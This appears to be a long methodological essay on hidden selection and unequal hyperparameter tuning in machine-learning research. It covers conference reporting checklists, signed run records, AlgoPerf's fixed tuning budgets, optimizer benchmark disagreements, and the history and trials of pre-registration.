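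The easiest option is to publish every trial and its score in chronological order. Card and colleagues mention a similar recommendation from Sculley and colleagues that researchers record results in a time-stamped document throughout a project. Such a list doesn't provide an expected score, but readers would learn how many trials there were and when the best one occurred.

### What conferences require

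Card and colleagues also wrote a checklist for authors. For any hyperparameter search, it includes the range of each hyperparameter, the best configuration, the number of trials, the method of choosing values, and expected validation performance or a similar measure. They checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018 against the list, and none reported everything on it. While 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges.

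Several conferences now require authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. At AAAI, a large general AI conference, authors must declare whether the paper states "the number and range of values tried per (hyper-) parameter during development". "During development" should include settings that the authors tried and dropped, but the checklist item covers the number of values, not the number of trials. An author who tried five values for each of four hyperparameters may have run 20 trials, by changing one setting at a time, or 625, by trying every combination.

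The item also leaves authors to decide what counts as a hyperparameter. Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, used a language model to extract hypotheses and results from 20 papers. They improved their prompt by querying the model "multiple times" on three papers, two of which were among the 20. Even though they were writing about reproducibility, they answered "Yes" to the AAAI item without giving a number. Whether a prompt is a hyperparameter is debatable, but they certainly chose theirs after seeing results.

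The NeurIPS checklist has no question about the number of trials. A guideline under its question on computing resources covers abandoned work. Authors should disclose whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper", but they don't have to say how much more.

Authors can also easily overlook a guideline. Dening and colleagues answered "Yes" to this checklist question in their benchmark of survival models, and described their hardware, running times and limit of 15 hours per experiment. They did not mention preliminary experiments there, although their paper explains that they chose the 15-hour limit after some initial runs. Those runs probably did no harm, and Dening and colleagues documented their work far better than most, but their answer is incomplete. NeurIPS (2026)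 tells reviewers in its handbook that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, which at least gives authors little reason to lie.

### The CVPR compute form

In 2026 CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, began a pilot scheme in which every submission had to include a form about computing. The form has five sections, and CVPR made only two of them compulsory:

| Section | Content | Status |
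|--|--|--|
| 1 | Hardware | Required |
| 2 | Computing needed to reproduce the main result, for the final model and the strongest baseline | Optional |
| 3 | Total computing for the project, including failed attempts | Optional |
| 4 | Anonymised logs of training runs | Optional |
| 5 | Verification and submission | Required |

The form's two compulsory sections take about five minutes, and authors who did not want to report any data could submit the form with an explanation instead. Only the optional Sections 3 and 4 could reveal how many attempts lay behind a result, so authors could comply fully without disclosing anything about selection. CVPR encouraged fuller answers with awards, the highest of which went to a team of six, according to PolyU's *CVPR Compute Transparency Champion Award* (2026).

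A paper's readers and reviewers don't benefit directly from the form. A separate committee processes the data and promises to publish only anonymised, aggregate results. CVPR also deletes the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference. That protects authors, but it prevents anyone from later checking whether results that took more attempts were less likely to hold up.

No full analysis of the forms appears to be public yet. The newsletter *CVPR 2026 Recap* (mlhonk, 2026) reports that a breakdown of the survey showed a strong correlation between acceptance and the number of graphics processors. mlhonk thinks the main reason is that more processors allow more experiments, and so a better chance of finding something that works. This describes the best-of-n effect as an advantage, and the effect may well be part of the explanation. But laboratories with many processors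 also tend to have more staff and can train larger models. The correlation with hardware cannot separate these causes, though the optional figures for total computing might help.

### Whether checklists have helped

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) is the largest study of the effect of checklists. It analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021, all based on the one from *Show Your Work*. Reporting rates were higher than in the 50 papers from 2018 for eight of the ten items that could be compared. Fewer than half of the authors said they had reported the number of search trials, compared with 10% in 2018.

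The comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, since Card and colleagues read the 2018 papers themselves, while the later figures come from authors describing their own work. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge this. Some authors who did not report a number had no search to describe, as 22% of submissions marked every hyperparameter question as not applicable. Reporting rates barely changed over the year the study covers, so any improvement seems to have come soon after the checklist was introduced.

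The conferences also changed the questions. NAACL 2021 asked for the number of training and evaluation runs instead of the number of search trials. EMNLP 2020 asked for expected validation performance or a similar measure that depends on the number of trials, while EMNLP 2021 accepted any summary statistics, such as error bars. The share of authors who answered "yes" to that item differed by 27 percentage points between the two years.

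Submissions with more "yes" answers on the compulsory form were more likely to be accepted, except for those with "yes" for every answer. These made up 4.5% to 7.3% of submissions at each conference, and their acceptance rate was 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these submitters were rushing through the form. Careful researchers probably both report more and write better papers, so the general trend does not show that reporting more improves a paper's chances.

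Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, reviewed the first year of the NeurIPS checklist, 2019, and found no conclusive evidence that it had improved papers. Of the reviewers asked, 34% said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission. Two language-processing conferences asked reviewers a similar question in 2021, and 77% found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

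Pineau and colleagues could also roughly check whether authors answered honestly. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this in 71.5% of those cases, though some reviewers may have missed code that was there. Whether a paper comes with code is one of the easiest claims to check, but reviewers have no way to check the reported number of trials.

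### Signed records of every run

Keita and Homan (2026) object in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that a checklist depends entirely on the honesty of the person filling it in. Someone who invented a table of results can tick every box. At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues tested a language model that helps authors compare their checklist answers with their paper. Keita and Homan note that such a tool can find a missing description of error bars but cannot tell whether the error bars came from real runs.

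They want conferences to require a record that the author cannot alter. They have built a program for this, K-Veritas, which works as follows:

1. The researcher types "kveritas run" in front of the command that starts her experiment.
2. While the experiment runs, the program saves its output, takes fingerprints of the code files, and measures processor and memory use every second.
3. At the end, it condenses the whole record into a code of 64 characters, which would change if anybody edited any part of the record. It sends only this code to a separate service.
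4. The service signs the code with a digital key that the researcher does not have. Anyone can then check whether the record she publishes is the one that the service signed.

The program also registers every run with the service when it ends, including runs that failed or that the researcher interrupted. The final record includes the number of runs and the number she kept. This count is the most useful part of the proposal for addressing hidden selection, because it gives readers a value for n that does not depend on the researcher's memory.

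The count can still miss attempts because it covers commands, and a single command can start a script that trains 100 configurations. A reader would have to look at the code or the output to notice. Keita and Homan also concede that the program cannot record runs made without it. They suggest that pre-registration would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Keita and Homan's proposal is aimed mainly at fabrication, not hand-tuning. The student who tried six configurations had nothing to hide and just didn't think the first five were worth mentioning. Ordinary logging software would have counted her trials without any signatures. They reply that authors control such logs and can choose which runs to share. This matters to a reader who suspects deliberate selection, but a conference that only wanted honest authors to remember to report their failed trials could ask for an ordinary log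 now.

Keita and Homan propose that conferences first accept signed records voluntarily, then expect them, and finally reject, or at least examine more closely, experimental papers that lack them. They estimate this would take three to eight years. Even then, a researcher could try 50 configurations without the program, train the best one again with it, and receive a valid signed record of a single run.

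## Fixing the tuning budget in advance

Fixing the tuning budget in advance prevents unequal comparisons, whereas reporting the number of trials only lets readers notice them. Before the experiment, the researcher decides how many trials every method will get and which values each search may try. A program then picks the configurations. In the earlier example with two identical methods, equal budgets would have cut New's chance of winning from 95% to 50%.

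COSEAL is a research network on selecting and tuning algorithms automatically. Its guidelines, *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), recommend automatic search over manual tuning, even though it can take a lot of computation. Every method should get the same budget, and a baseline should ideally get as much attention as the new method. The search space should include the existing default values and be broad enough to contain the best ones. Researchers should also document the search so that others can repeat it.

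### The AlgoPerf competition

AlgoPerf, run by the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, is the most complete attempt to put such rules into practice. It compares training algorithms, meaning an optimizer together with its learning-rate schedule and its settings or search space. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that they designed it because the paper that introduces an optimizer is usually also the main evidence for it, and the people who wrote that paper control the baselines.

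Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe the first competition, which worked as follows:

1. Each team submitted a training algorithm and one search space for all tasks, or a list of five configurations. Only the batch size could differ between tasks.
2. The organisers ran every entry on the same hardware and the same eight tasks, which included recognising speech, translating text and reconstructing MRI scans. Each task had a target validation score and a time limit.
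3. For each task, a program drew five configurations from the search space. The entry's time was that of the first configuration to reach the target.
4. The organisers repeated this with five different seeds and used the median time.

The original design allowed 20 trials. The organisers cut this to five to reduce computation and make it harder for entrants to overfit the tasks.

In a separate track for algorithms that tune themselves, entries had to use one configuration for every task or adjust their own settings during training. They had three times as long to reach the target, but any time they spent trying out settings counted toward that limit.

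Entrants could still have fitted their search spaces to the eight public tasks. To discourage this, the organisers waited until the entries were final and then drew six variants of the tasks, such as the MRI network with a different activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input). An entry that failed on a variant lost its score on the original task.

Ten teams submitted 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo, from a team at Meta, won the main track and trained about 28% faster than the baseline. The baseline was hard to beat because Dahl and colleagues had run tens of thousands of tuning trials while building it and the alternatives. In the self-tuning track, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. AdamW is Adam with a separate weight-decay step, and the schedule-free version doesn't need a schedule for lowering the learning rate. No entry in either track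 reached the target on every task.

Without the held-out variants, only two entries in the main track would have changed places. Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed dropping the variants to save work, though they noted that the prospect of being tested on them may have discouraged overfitting. Scoring the whole competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors, or more than five years for a single machine.

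### The 2026 round

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* gives the latest results, for 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks, including language modelling. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again and reached the target on six of the nine.

The runner-up was labelled AdEMAMix, after an optimizer that adds a longer memory of past gradients to AdamW. Its settings phased in this memory over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the longer memory came 12th, even though its settings were the best of 100 configurations on the same nine tasks.

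Tuning also explains most of the gap between two entries that used the same optimizer, Muon. One scored 0.42 and the other 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the fastest on every task. The organisers removed the differences between the entries one at a time. Switching software and spreading the work better across processors added 0.03 to the lower score, and switching to the other entry's hyperparameters added 0.11.

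The ranking also depends on the target scores. The organisers recalculated it with every target 10% easier to reach:

| Entry | Official rank | Rank with easier targets |
|--|--|--|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, PyTorch version | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, effectively AdamW | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, JAX version | 5 | 1 |
| Muon, PyTorch version | 6 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix with its longer memory | 12 | 2 |

The organisers set the targets beforehand, so no entrant could exploit this. Still, a reader who needs only a nearly optimal model would choose a different optimizer from one who needs the last few percent of performance.

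### Borrowed settings in MLPerf

MLPerf Training, another MLCommons benchmark, measures how fast a computer system can train a given model. A chip maker or other entrant with more engineers could win by tuning more instead of building a faster system. MLPerf therefore lists the hyperparameters that entrants may change and the permitted values for each, such as any positive integer or a fixed grid. According to the chip maker AMD, the list for one recent language-model benchmark contains only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of examples over which the learning rate warms up.

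Once the entries are in, a company may also borrow a competitor's hyperparameters for the same benchmark and run its own system again, so one company's long search can help everyone. In slides from 2020, MLPerf reported that hyperparameters were "surprisingly portable at similar scales" and that borrowing works.

Borrowing settings suits MLPerf because everyone trains the same model on the same data, but it doesn't suit a comparison of optimizers, because each optimizer needs different settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW.

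The ratio between two optimizers' best learning rates is not fixed either. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon's best learning rate for adapting language models was about a third of AdamW's. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), it was about twice AdamW's for models that simulate physical systems.

### Optimizers under controlled tuning

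Researchers have called for equal tuning of optimizers since at least 2019, when the paper introducing *DeepOBS*, a software package for testing optimizers, recommended giving every method the same computing budget. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, compared versions of Adam and SGD at several budgets and found Adam the most practical choice, especially when the budget was small. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, compared 15 optimizers in about 50,000 training runs and found that none consistently beat Adam.

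Those studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate Muon and the current practice of training language models. AdamW scales the update for each weight separately, whereas Muon and similar optimizers, such as SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix and compute the update for the whole matrix. Papers introducing new optimizers have often claimed that their optimizer trains language models twice as fast as AdamW.

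Wen and colleagues traced many of these claims to a weak baseline. Several papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3's 2020 training recipe. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

They then tuned 11 optimizers on models with up to about 520 million weights. For each optimizer, they adjusted one hyperparameter at a time and repeated this until nothing improved. The optimizers all had the same stopping rule but got different numbers of trials. This is a reasonable alternative to a fixed budget when the question is how good each method can get. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, measured by the amount of text needed to reach the same error. With 1.2 billion weights, the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times.

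A second large study ranked the optimizers differently. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. AdEMAMix and MARS, both relatives of AdamW, did best on models with 720 million weights, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon clearly ahead of MARS.

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 20,000 to 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and both AdEMAMix and MARS work by averaging out noise. For the largest models, where the batch sizes were closer, Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008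 usually worked better. This is one side's account, but it is specific enough to test. As in Cooper and colleagues' work on hyperparameter deception, two careful searches led to opposite conclusions.

Later work has not settled the size of Muon's advantage. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports an advantage of 1.4 to 1.7 times. At least one of its models had only 51 million weights, so the higher figure may fit the finding that the advantage shrinks as models grow.

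Researchers also have to choose the unit of the budget. In the study of physical simulations, Muon and SOAP had 18% lower error than AdamW after the same number of passes through the data. But each pass took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP, so their advantage was considerably smaller at equal running time. In the time AdamW needs for 20 trials, Muon would complete about 14 and SOAP about 12.

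### Repeating the whole procedure

Even with equal budgets, one search per method gives only one result per method, and either could be lucky. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend repeating the whole procedure, including the tuning. Each repetition uses a new split of the data and new random seeds. The researcher scores both methods on the same split and counts how often each wins:

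P(A > B) ≈ (number of splits on which A scores higher than B) ÷ (number of splits)

This number is easier to interpret than a difference in average scores. For example, the 56-layer network in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments would beat the 44-layer one about 64% of the time.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest calling a method meaningfully better if it wins at least 75% of the time. Detecting such a difference takes about 29 pairs of results, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing a real difference. Detecting a 64% win rate would take about 100 pairs.

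With 20 trials per search, repeating the full procedure 29 times for two methods takes 29 × 2 × 20 = 1,160 training runs. Tuning each method once and then retraining the winning configuration 29 times takes only 2 × (20 + 29) = 98 runs. However, every repetition then depends on the same search, so a lucky search for one method affects all 29 of its results.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that the reduced version came closer to the full procedure when they varied everything else they could, including the data split, the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In their experiments, the reduced version needed 1/51 as much computing. Neither version can correct a poorly chosen search space, since every repetition would use the same space.

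### Equal trials after unequal preparation

The choice of search space, often shaped by earlier hand-tuning, can make a comparison unfair even with equal budgets. Suppose a researcher spends a month trying out her new optimizer and learns that its learning rate should lie between 0.0003 and 0.001. She then runs 20 trials each of the new optimizer and the baseline, so her paper can truthfully report equal budgets, but she searches a range 500 times as wide for the baseline.

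The 2026 AlgoPerf study contains a similar comparison, with 100 configurations of each optimizer. DiLoCo, which led at the smallest budgets, was tuned over learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.001, while NadamW, a close relative of AdamW, was tuned over 0.00001 to 0.005. DiLoCo's failure rate was 1% and NadamW's was 70%. Some of that difference may come from DiLoCo being more forgiving, but a much narrower range also makes failures rarer. With NadamW's range, only about 19% of DiLoCo's draws would have fallen between 0.0003 and 0.001, and a set of five trials would have missed that interval entirely about a third of the time.

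Distributed Shampoo, which won the first AlgoPerf competition, also benefited from earlier tuning. Its team submitted a list of five configurations, as did the second-place team. The rules counted those five trials but not the runs used to choose them.

This is fair in AlgoPerf because anyone can use the published list, and because the lists had to work on all eight tasks. But the result applies only to Shampoo with those five configurations. Kasimbeg and colleagues say the same of all such comparisons, since nobody can measure an algorithm apart from a specific implementation of it.

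An ordinary paper has no held-out tasks, and its readers usually cannot see how the researcher chose the search ranges. The COSEAL advice to take ranges from established publications helps with baselines, but a new method has no published ranges. A stricter rule would count the exploratory runs against the new method's budget, but the researcher would need a complete log of those runs to apply it.

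### Small budgets and methods with many settings

Equal budgets favour methods that are easy to tune. In the earlier example with three important hyperparameters, one random configuration in eight was good. With seven, the share falls to one in 128. The table shows the chance that a random search finds at least one good configuration.

| Trials | Three hyperparameters | Seven hyperparameters |
|--|--|--|
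| 5 | 49% | 4% |
| 20 | 93% | 15% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 54% |

A method with seven hyperparameters could be much better than its rival and still lose almost every comparison with a budget of five tuning trials. AdEMAMix has seven, and 85% of its configurations failed in the AlgoPerf study.

Whether a small tuning budget biases a comparison depends on the comparison's purpose. AlgoPerf's organisers deliberately reward methods that work after a few trials, but someone who will train thousands of models with the same settings can justify a long search. A curve of expected validation performance suits both cases because it covers a range of budgets. A comparison can also show how much a poor hyperparameter choice worsens results, as *OmniOpt* (2026) does by shifting each optimizer's learning rate.

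### Tuning small models in place of large ones

The largest models are too expensive to train more than once or twice, so researchers can't give each method 20 trials at full size. Instead, they tune small models and carry the settings over. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text, and developers usually increase both together. If both grow in proportion, one run with 1.2 billion weights takes about as much computation as 85 runs with 130 million.

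Wen and colleagues tuned models of three smaller sizes, fitted a formula for how the best settings change with size, and used it to set the hyperparameters at 1.2 billion weights. The 1.1-times advantage over AdamW that they report for matrix-based optimizers at that size therefore depends on extrapolated settings. If the formula worked better for AdamW than for the matrix-based optimizers, the true advantage would be larger.

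Short runs can mislead in the same way as small models. Wen and colleagues found that the error curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. A researcher who stops every run halfway to save time may therefore pick the wrong optimizer.

Semenov and colleagues chose settings for their smallest models on runs of 2.1 billion tokens, then reused them for runs up to eight times as long. When they tuned again for the longest runs, a commonly used AdamW setting did worse than an alternative, and SOAP and a version of Muon narrowed AdEMAMix's lead. The first ranking had partly reflected how well each optimizer's settings carried over to longer training.

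The AlgoPerf organisers measured this in their sweeps. They picked the best of the 100 configurations for each of the nine tasks separately, and also the best single configuration for all nine. They scored speed relative to the time limit, so a score of 2 means that training took half the time allowed. For runs that fell short of the target, they estimated the finishing time.

| Optimizer | Best configuration for each task | One configuration for all tasks | Share of speed kept |
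|--|--|--|--|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NadamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon was fastest when tuned on the task itself, but NadamW was slightly faster when the same settings had to be used on every task. A team that can train its large model only once is closer to the second case.

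## Pre-registering machine-learning experiments

Pre-registration lets readers check that a researcher fixed her tuning budget before the experiment, because she deposits her plan somewhere that records the date before she sees any results. Without it, readers usually have only her word. Psychologists and medical researchers pre-register routinely, but machine-learning researchers have tried it in three workshops, one small study and a few isolated projects.

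### Registration in psychology and medicine

A psychologist typically pre-registers a study by filling in a short form on a website such as AsPredicted (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021, *Preregistering NLP Research*). She states her hypothesis, what she will measure, how many participants she will recruit, which observations she will exclude and how she will analyse the rest. The website dates the form, and she can keep it private until she publishes. Because she has named the number of participants, she cannot quietly collect more data until the result becomes significant. She may still change the plan, but she has to report the change and the reason in her paper, so readers can tell which choices she made after seeing the data.

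Medical researchers set up the first registries in the 1960s, originally to help recruit participants. According to Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, modern preregistration began in 1974, when Martin Johnson, editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a scheme in which experimenters set out their hypotheses and designs before starting.

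A registered report is a stronger form of pre-registration, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to the guide *Practical routes to preregistration*. At Stage 1, reviewers judge whether the question is interesting and whether the study can answer it. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the agreed methods. She needs the editor's approval even for minor changes. At Stage 2, she adds the results and any unplanned analyses, which she must label as exploratory.

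*Preregistration in practice* recounts that Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Ordinary journals may reject sound negative results, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so the gap does not mean that half of ordinary findings are false.

Parapsychology offers a cleaner comparison because most scientists believe the effects it studies don't exist. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers on topics such as extrasensory perception, found significant results in 11 of 131 tests (8.4%) in the registered papers and 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the unregistered ones. If the effects don't exist and the tests used the usual threshold, about 5% should be significant. The rate in the registered papers is consistent with that (the 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 16.8%), and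 the rate in the unregistered papers is far above it.

### The workshops of 2019 to 2021

Machine-learning researchers started with the stronger version, although they called it pre-registration. In *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) invited papers without results to a workshop at ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference. Authors had to submit by 20 July and could run their experiments between 10 August and 26 October. The organisers argued that reviewers reward small gains on benchmarks, so good ideas that fail go unpublished and other groups waste time trying them. CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019), the workshop's page in the conference proceedings, lists five papers.

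The format moved to NeurIPS in December 2020, with talks by researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Joelle Pineau. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, asked reviewers to judge the argument for an idea and the design of its test, because there were no results to compare yet. Authors then ran the experiments and submitted the full paper. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers on subjects including hand-pose estimation and a simulated cerebellum.

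At least one accepted proposal is missing from that volume. A study of antagonistic agents in multi-player games had a talk at the workshop, but none of the 23 papers is by its speaker. The other seven contributed talks all have a paper in the volume. Authors drop projects for many reasons unrelated to their results, but if failed experiments are more likely to stay unwritten, the selection the workshop was meant to remove returns at the final stage.

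The workshop's site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, gives the 2021 rules. Authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages by 19 September, received a decision by 22 October and presented the idea on 13 December. They had until early May 2022 to submit their results, and reviewers then checked whether they had made an honest attempt to run the promised experiments. The site lists ten accepted proposals. Their identification numbers go up to 29, which suggests about 29 submissions, though submission systems often number withdrawn and unfinished entries too.

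The organisers opened the 2021 workshop with a summary of the positive and negative results so far, according to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021). The figures do not seem to have appeared in print, so the workshops can't be compared with the 44% in psychology. The participants' opinions do not seem to have been published either. *The pre-registration workshop* called the 2020 round a "successful pilot study" and mentioned requests to repeat it, but it was written by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, who organised that round. The organisers also held a 15-minute panel on the experience of the 2020 authors. Alex Hernández-García, who had published one of the five papers in 2019, helped to organise the 2021 workshop, so at least one author liked the format.

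dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, a bibliographic listing, shows volumes for 2020 and 2021 and none after that. The organisers do not seem to have published a reason. The format had obvious costs. Each paper went through review twice, and more than seven months passed between the 2021 proposal and results deadlines. A workshop could also offer little in return. A researcher whose experiment had already succeeded could send it to the main conference, where it would count for more.

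### Attempts since the workshops

The workshops led to publications, but conferences carried on as before. Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the workshops had apparently led neither to publications nor to a change in practice, but they were wrong about the publications. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI research venues do not require pre-registration and argues that they should.

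Conferences have instead focused on checking work after publication. NeurIPS added an official track for reproducibility studies in 2026, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026). Such a track can expose a weak baseline, but only after the paper that used it is published.

Software-engineering researchers have gone further towards registration. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) adapts the two-stage format to the field. Massacci (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, wants the field's main conferences to stop taking ordinary papers altogether. Authors would instead submit a proposal for review, and anyone could submit a report of the results the following year. This would help with unequal tuning, because someone other than the new method's inventors could run the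 comparison.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, ICML 2026) concerns behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported whichever result she liked.

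Vaccaro's template has researchers report the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, how many prompts they tried during piloting and which models they tested. The question about piloting would suit tuning equally well, since a configuration, like a prompt, is often the result of earlier trials. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarking less exposed to selection because fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices open, but this underrates researchers' freedom to choose search ranges and to tune one method more than another.

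In an ambitious recent attempt, *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) directed an AI agent for three months as it tested ways of shrinking language models with ideas from physics. Before each pilot experiment, predictions and criteria for giving up were posted to a public code repository. One idea was predicted to give a sparsity (roughly, the share of weights that a model can do without) between 0.55 and 0.75, and was to be dropped if the result was below 0.30. The result was 0.054, about the same as with a random rotation of the weights. Of the 18 studies concluded, 17 were negative. Lu published all of the verdicts, which is very rare in machine-learning research.

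Lu's project also exposed weaknesses that a registration date cannot fix. One program was supposed to block the agent from building or uploading a paper without an earlier registration, but nobody had connected it, and Lu found no evidence that it had ever run. The first two registration files have the same date as the pilots they describe, so an outsider has to rely on the order of events within a single day to tell which came first. In a third case the plan was fine, but some measurements came from text samples in which, on average, 84% of the positions were padding (filler that brings short texts up to a standard length). After Lu removed the padding, the correlation in one registered check that had passed fell from 0.52 to 0.05.

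### A form in two parts

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues designed a lighter procedure that needs no reviewers. Their main worry was that a researcher can redefine the problem until it looks easy. In an earlier study, Hofman and others had predicted how often people would re-post a social-media message. A model that predicted whether a message would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, because very few messages do. A model that predicted the actual number explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both might publish only the first result.

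The researcher therefore fills in Part A of the form before training anything and Part B after tuning but before testing. The table lists the form's fields, with sample answers for predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*.

| Part | Field | Sample answer |
|--|--|--|
| A | Research question | Who will survive? |
| A | Outcome to predict | Survived or died |
| A | Features used for the prediction | All 11 in the dataset, reduced by a named procedure |
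| A | Training data | Passenger records, with some reserved for validation |
| A | Test data | A random 20% of the records |
| A | Filtering and transformation | Remove records with missing values |
| A | Metrics | Precision among the 100 cases rated most likely |
| A | Baselines | Logistic regression with the same features |
| A | Anything else | No |
| B | Prediction method | Random forest |
| B | Training details, including seed, final hyperparameters and computing budget | 100 trees, seed 42, 10-fold cross-validation |
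| B | Earlier access to the test data | None |
| B | Further planned analyses | Accuracy by gender and class |
| B | Changes since Part A | Dropped sex and age |

Between Part A and Part B, the researcher can tune as much as she likes, by hand or automatically. Before Part A, she may look at the data, for example to find missing values, but not at how the features relate to the outcome. She can change her Part A answers later if she lists the changes in Part B. Hofman and colleagues suggest that saving each form in the project's code repository, with its date, could be enough.

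To see how people would use the form, the researchers recruited six doctoral students in machine learning at Northwestern University for individual 90-minute online sessions. The task was to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey of American 12th graders. Students could choose from 24 predictors, such as hours of television and sleep, and 12 outcomes, such as agreement with "Life often seems meaningless". Before the session, each student received training data with the values in the outcome columns shuffled, so they could inspect every variable but could not see how the predictors were related to the outcomes.

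Several students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the task, one predicting a category and the other a number, but settled on categories. Others had to be reminded to specify how they would transform the data or fill in missing answers. One student registered the mean as the replacement for missing values and later decided the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan. Part B went more quickly.

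At the end, Hofman and colleagues asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan, and one of them described a negative result as something to learn from. The other three described going back to the test data, although they had just heard an explanation of why a test set should be used only once. One would try a smaller network, another would vary the hyperparameters and then the features, and the last would use the test accuracy to see whether changes helped.

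Five of the six saw value in the procedure, and four mentioned that it could reduce machine learning's equivalent of p-hacking. All six also saw obstacles, including the time required, the loss of creativity and the ease with which someone could register one plan and follow another. One proposed automatically logging every step of data preparation and model training, which is close to what Keita and Homan later built.

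The study is useful for improving the form, but it cannot show that the form reduces bias, because it had no control group working without the form and did not measure how far anyone's reported score was from the truth. The students described what they would do in an imagined situation, with no paper at stake, and the researchers were present to remind them of the rules. Most had time to try only one type of model, so they did little of the tuning that the form is meant to regulate. The study also provides no evidence about unequal tuning, because Hofman and colleagues left out the question on baselines. They did not expect the students to know earlier work on the problem.

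Three of the six students would have gone back to the test data, which is evidence that the temptation is common, though the sample is tiny. Filling in the form did not remove that temptation. Jessica, one of the researchers, makes this point in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. She calls the procedure an honour system and thinks it would be dangerous to treat a registration as a stamp of good science.

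### The objection that tuning is exploration

Critics doubt that researchers can plan tuning in advance, because its purpose is to discover what works. Gelman and Loken, whose argument about forking paths is a main reason for pre-registration, had a similar doubt about their own work. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote them: "Our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time."

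Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a 2019 study of a version of BERT trained on many languages. It found that the model could transfer what it had learned from one language to another, and did so best between languages with similar structure. The researchers could hardly have predicted this, or even known to examine structure. Søgaard and colleagues worry that if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors will steer students towards safe, predictable questions.

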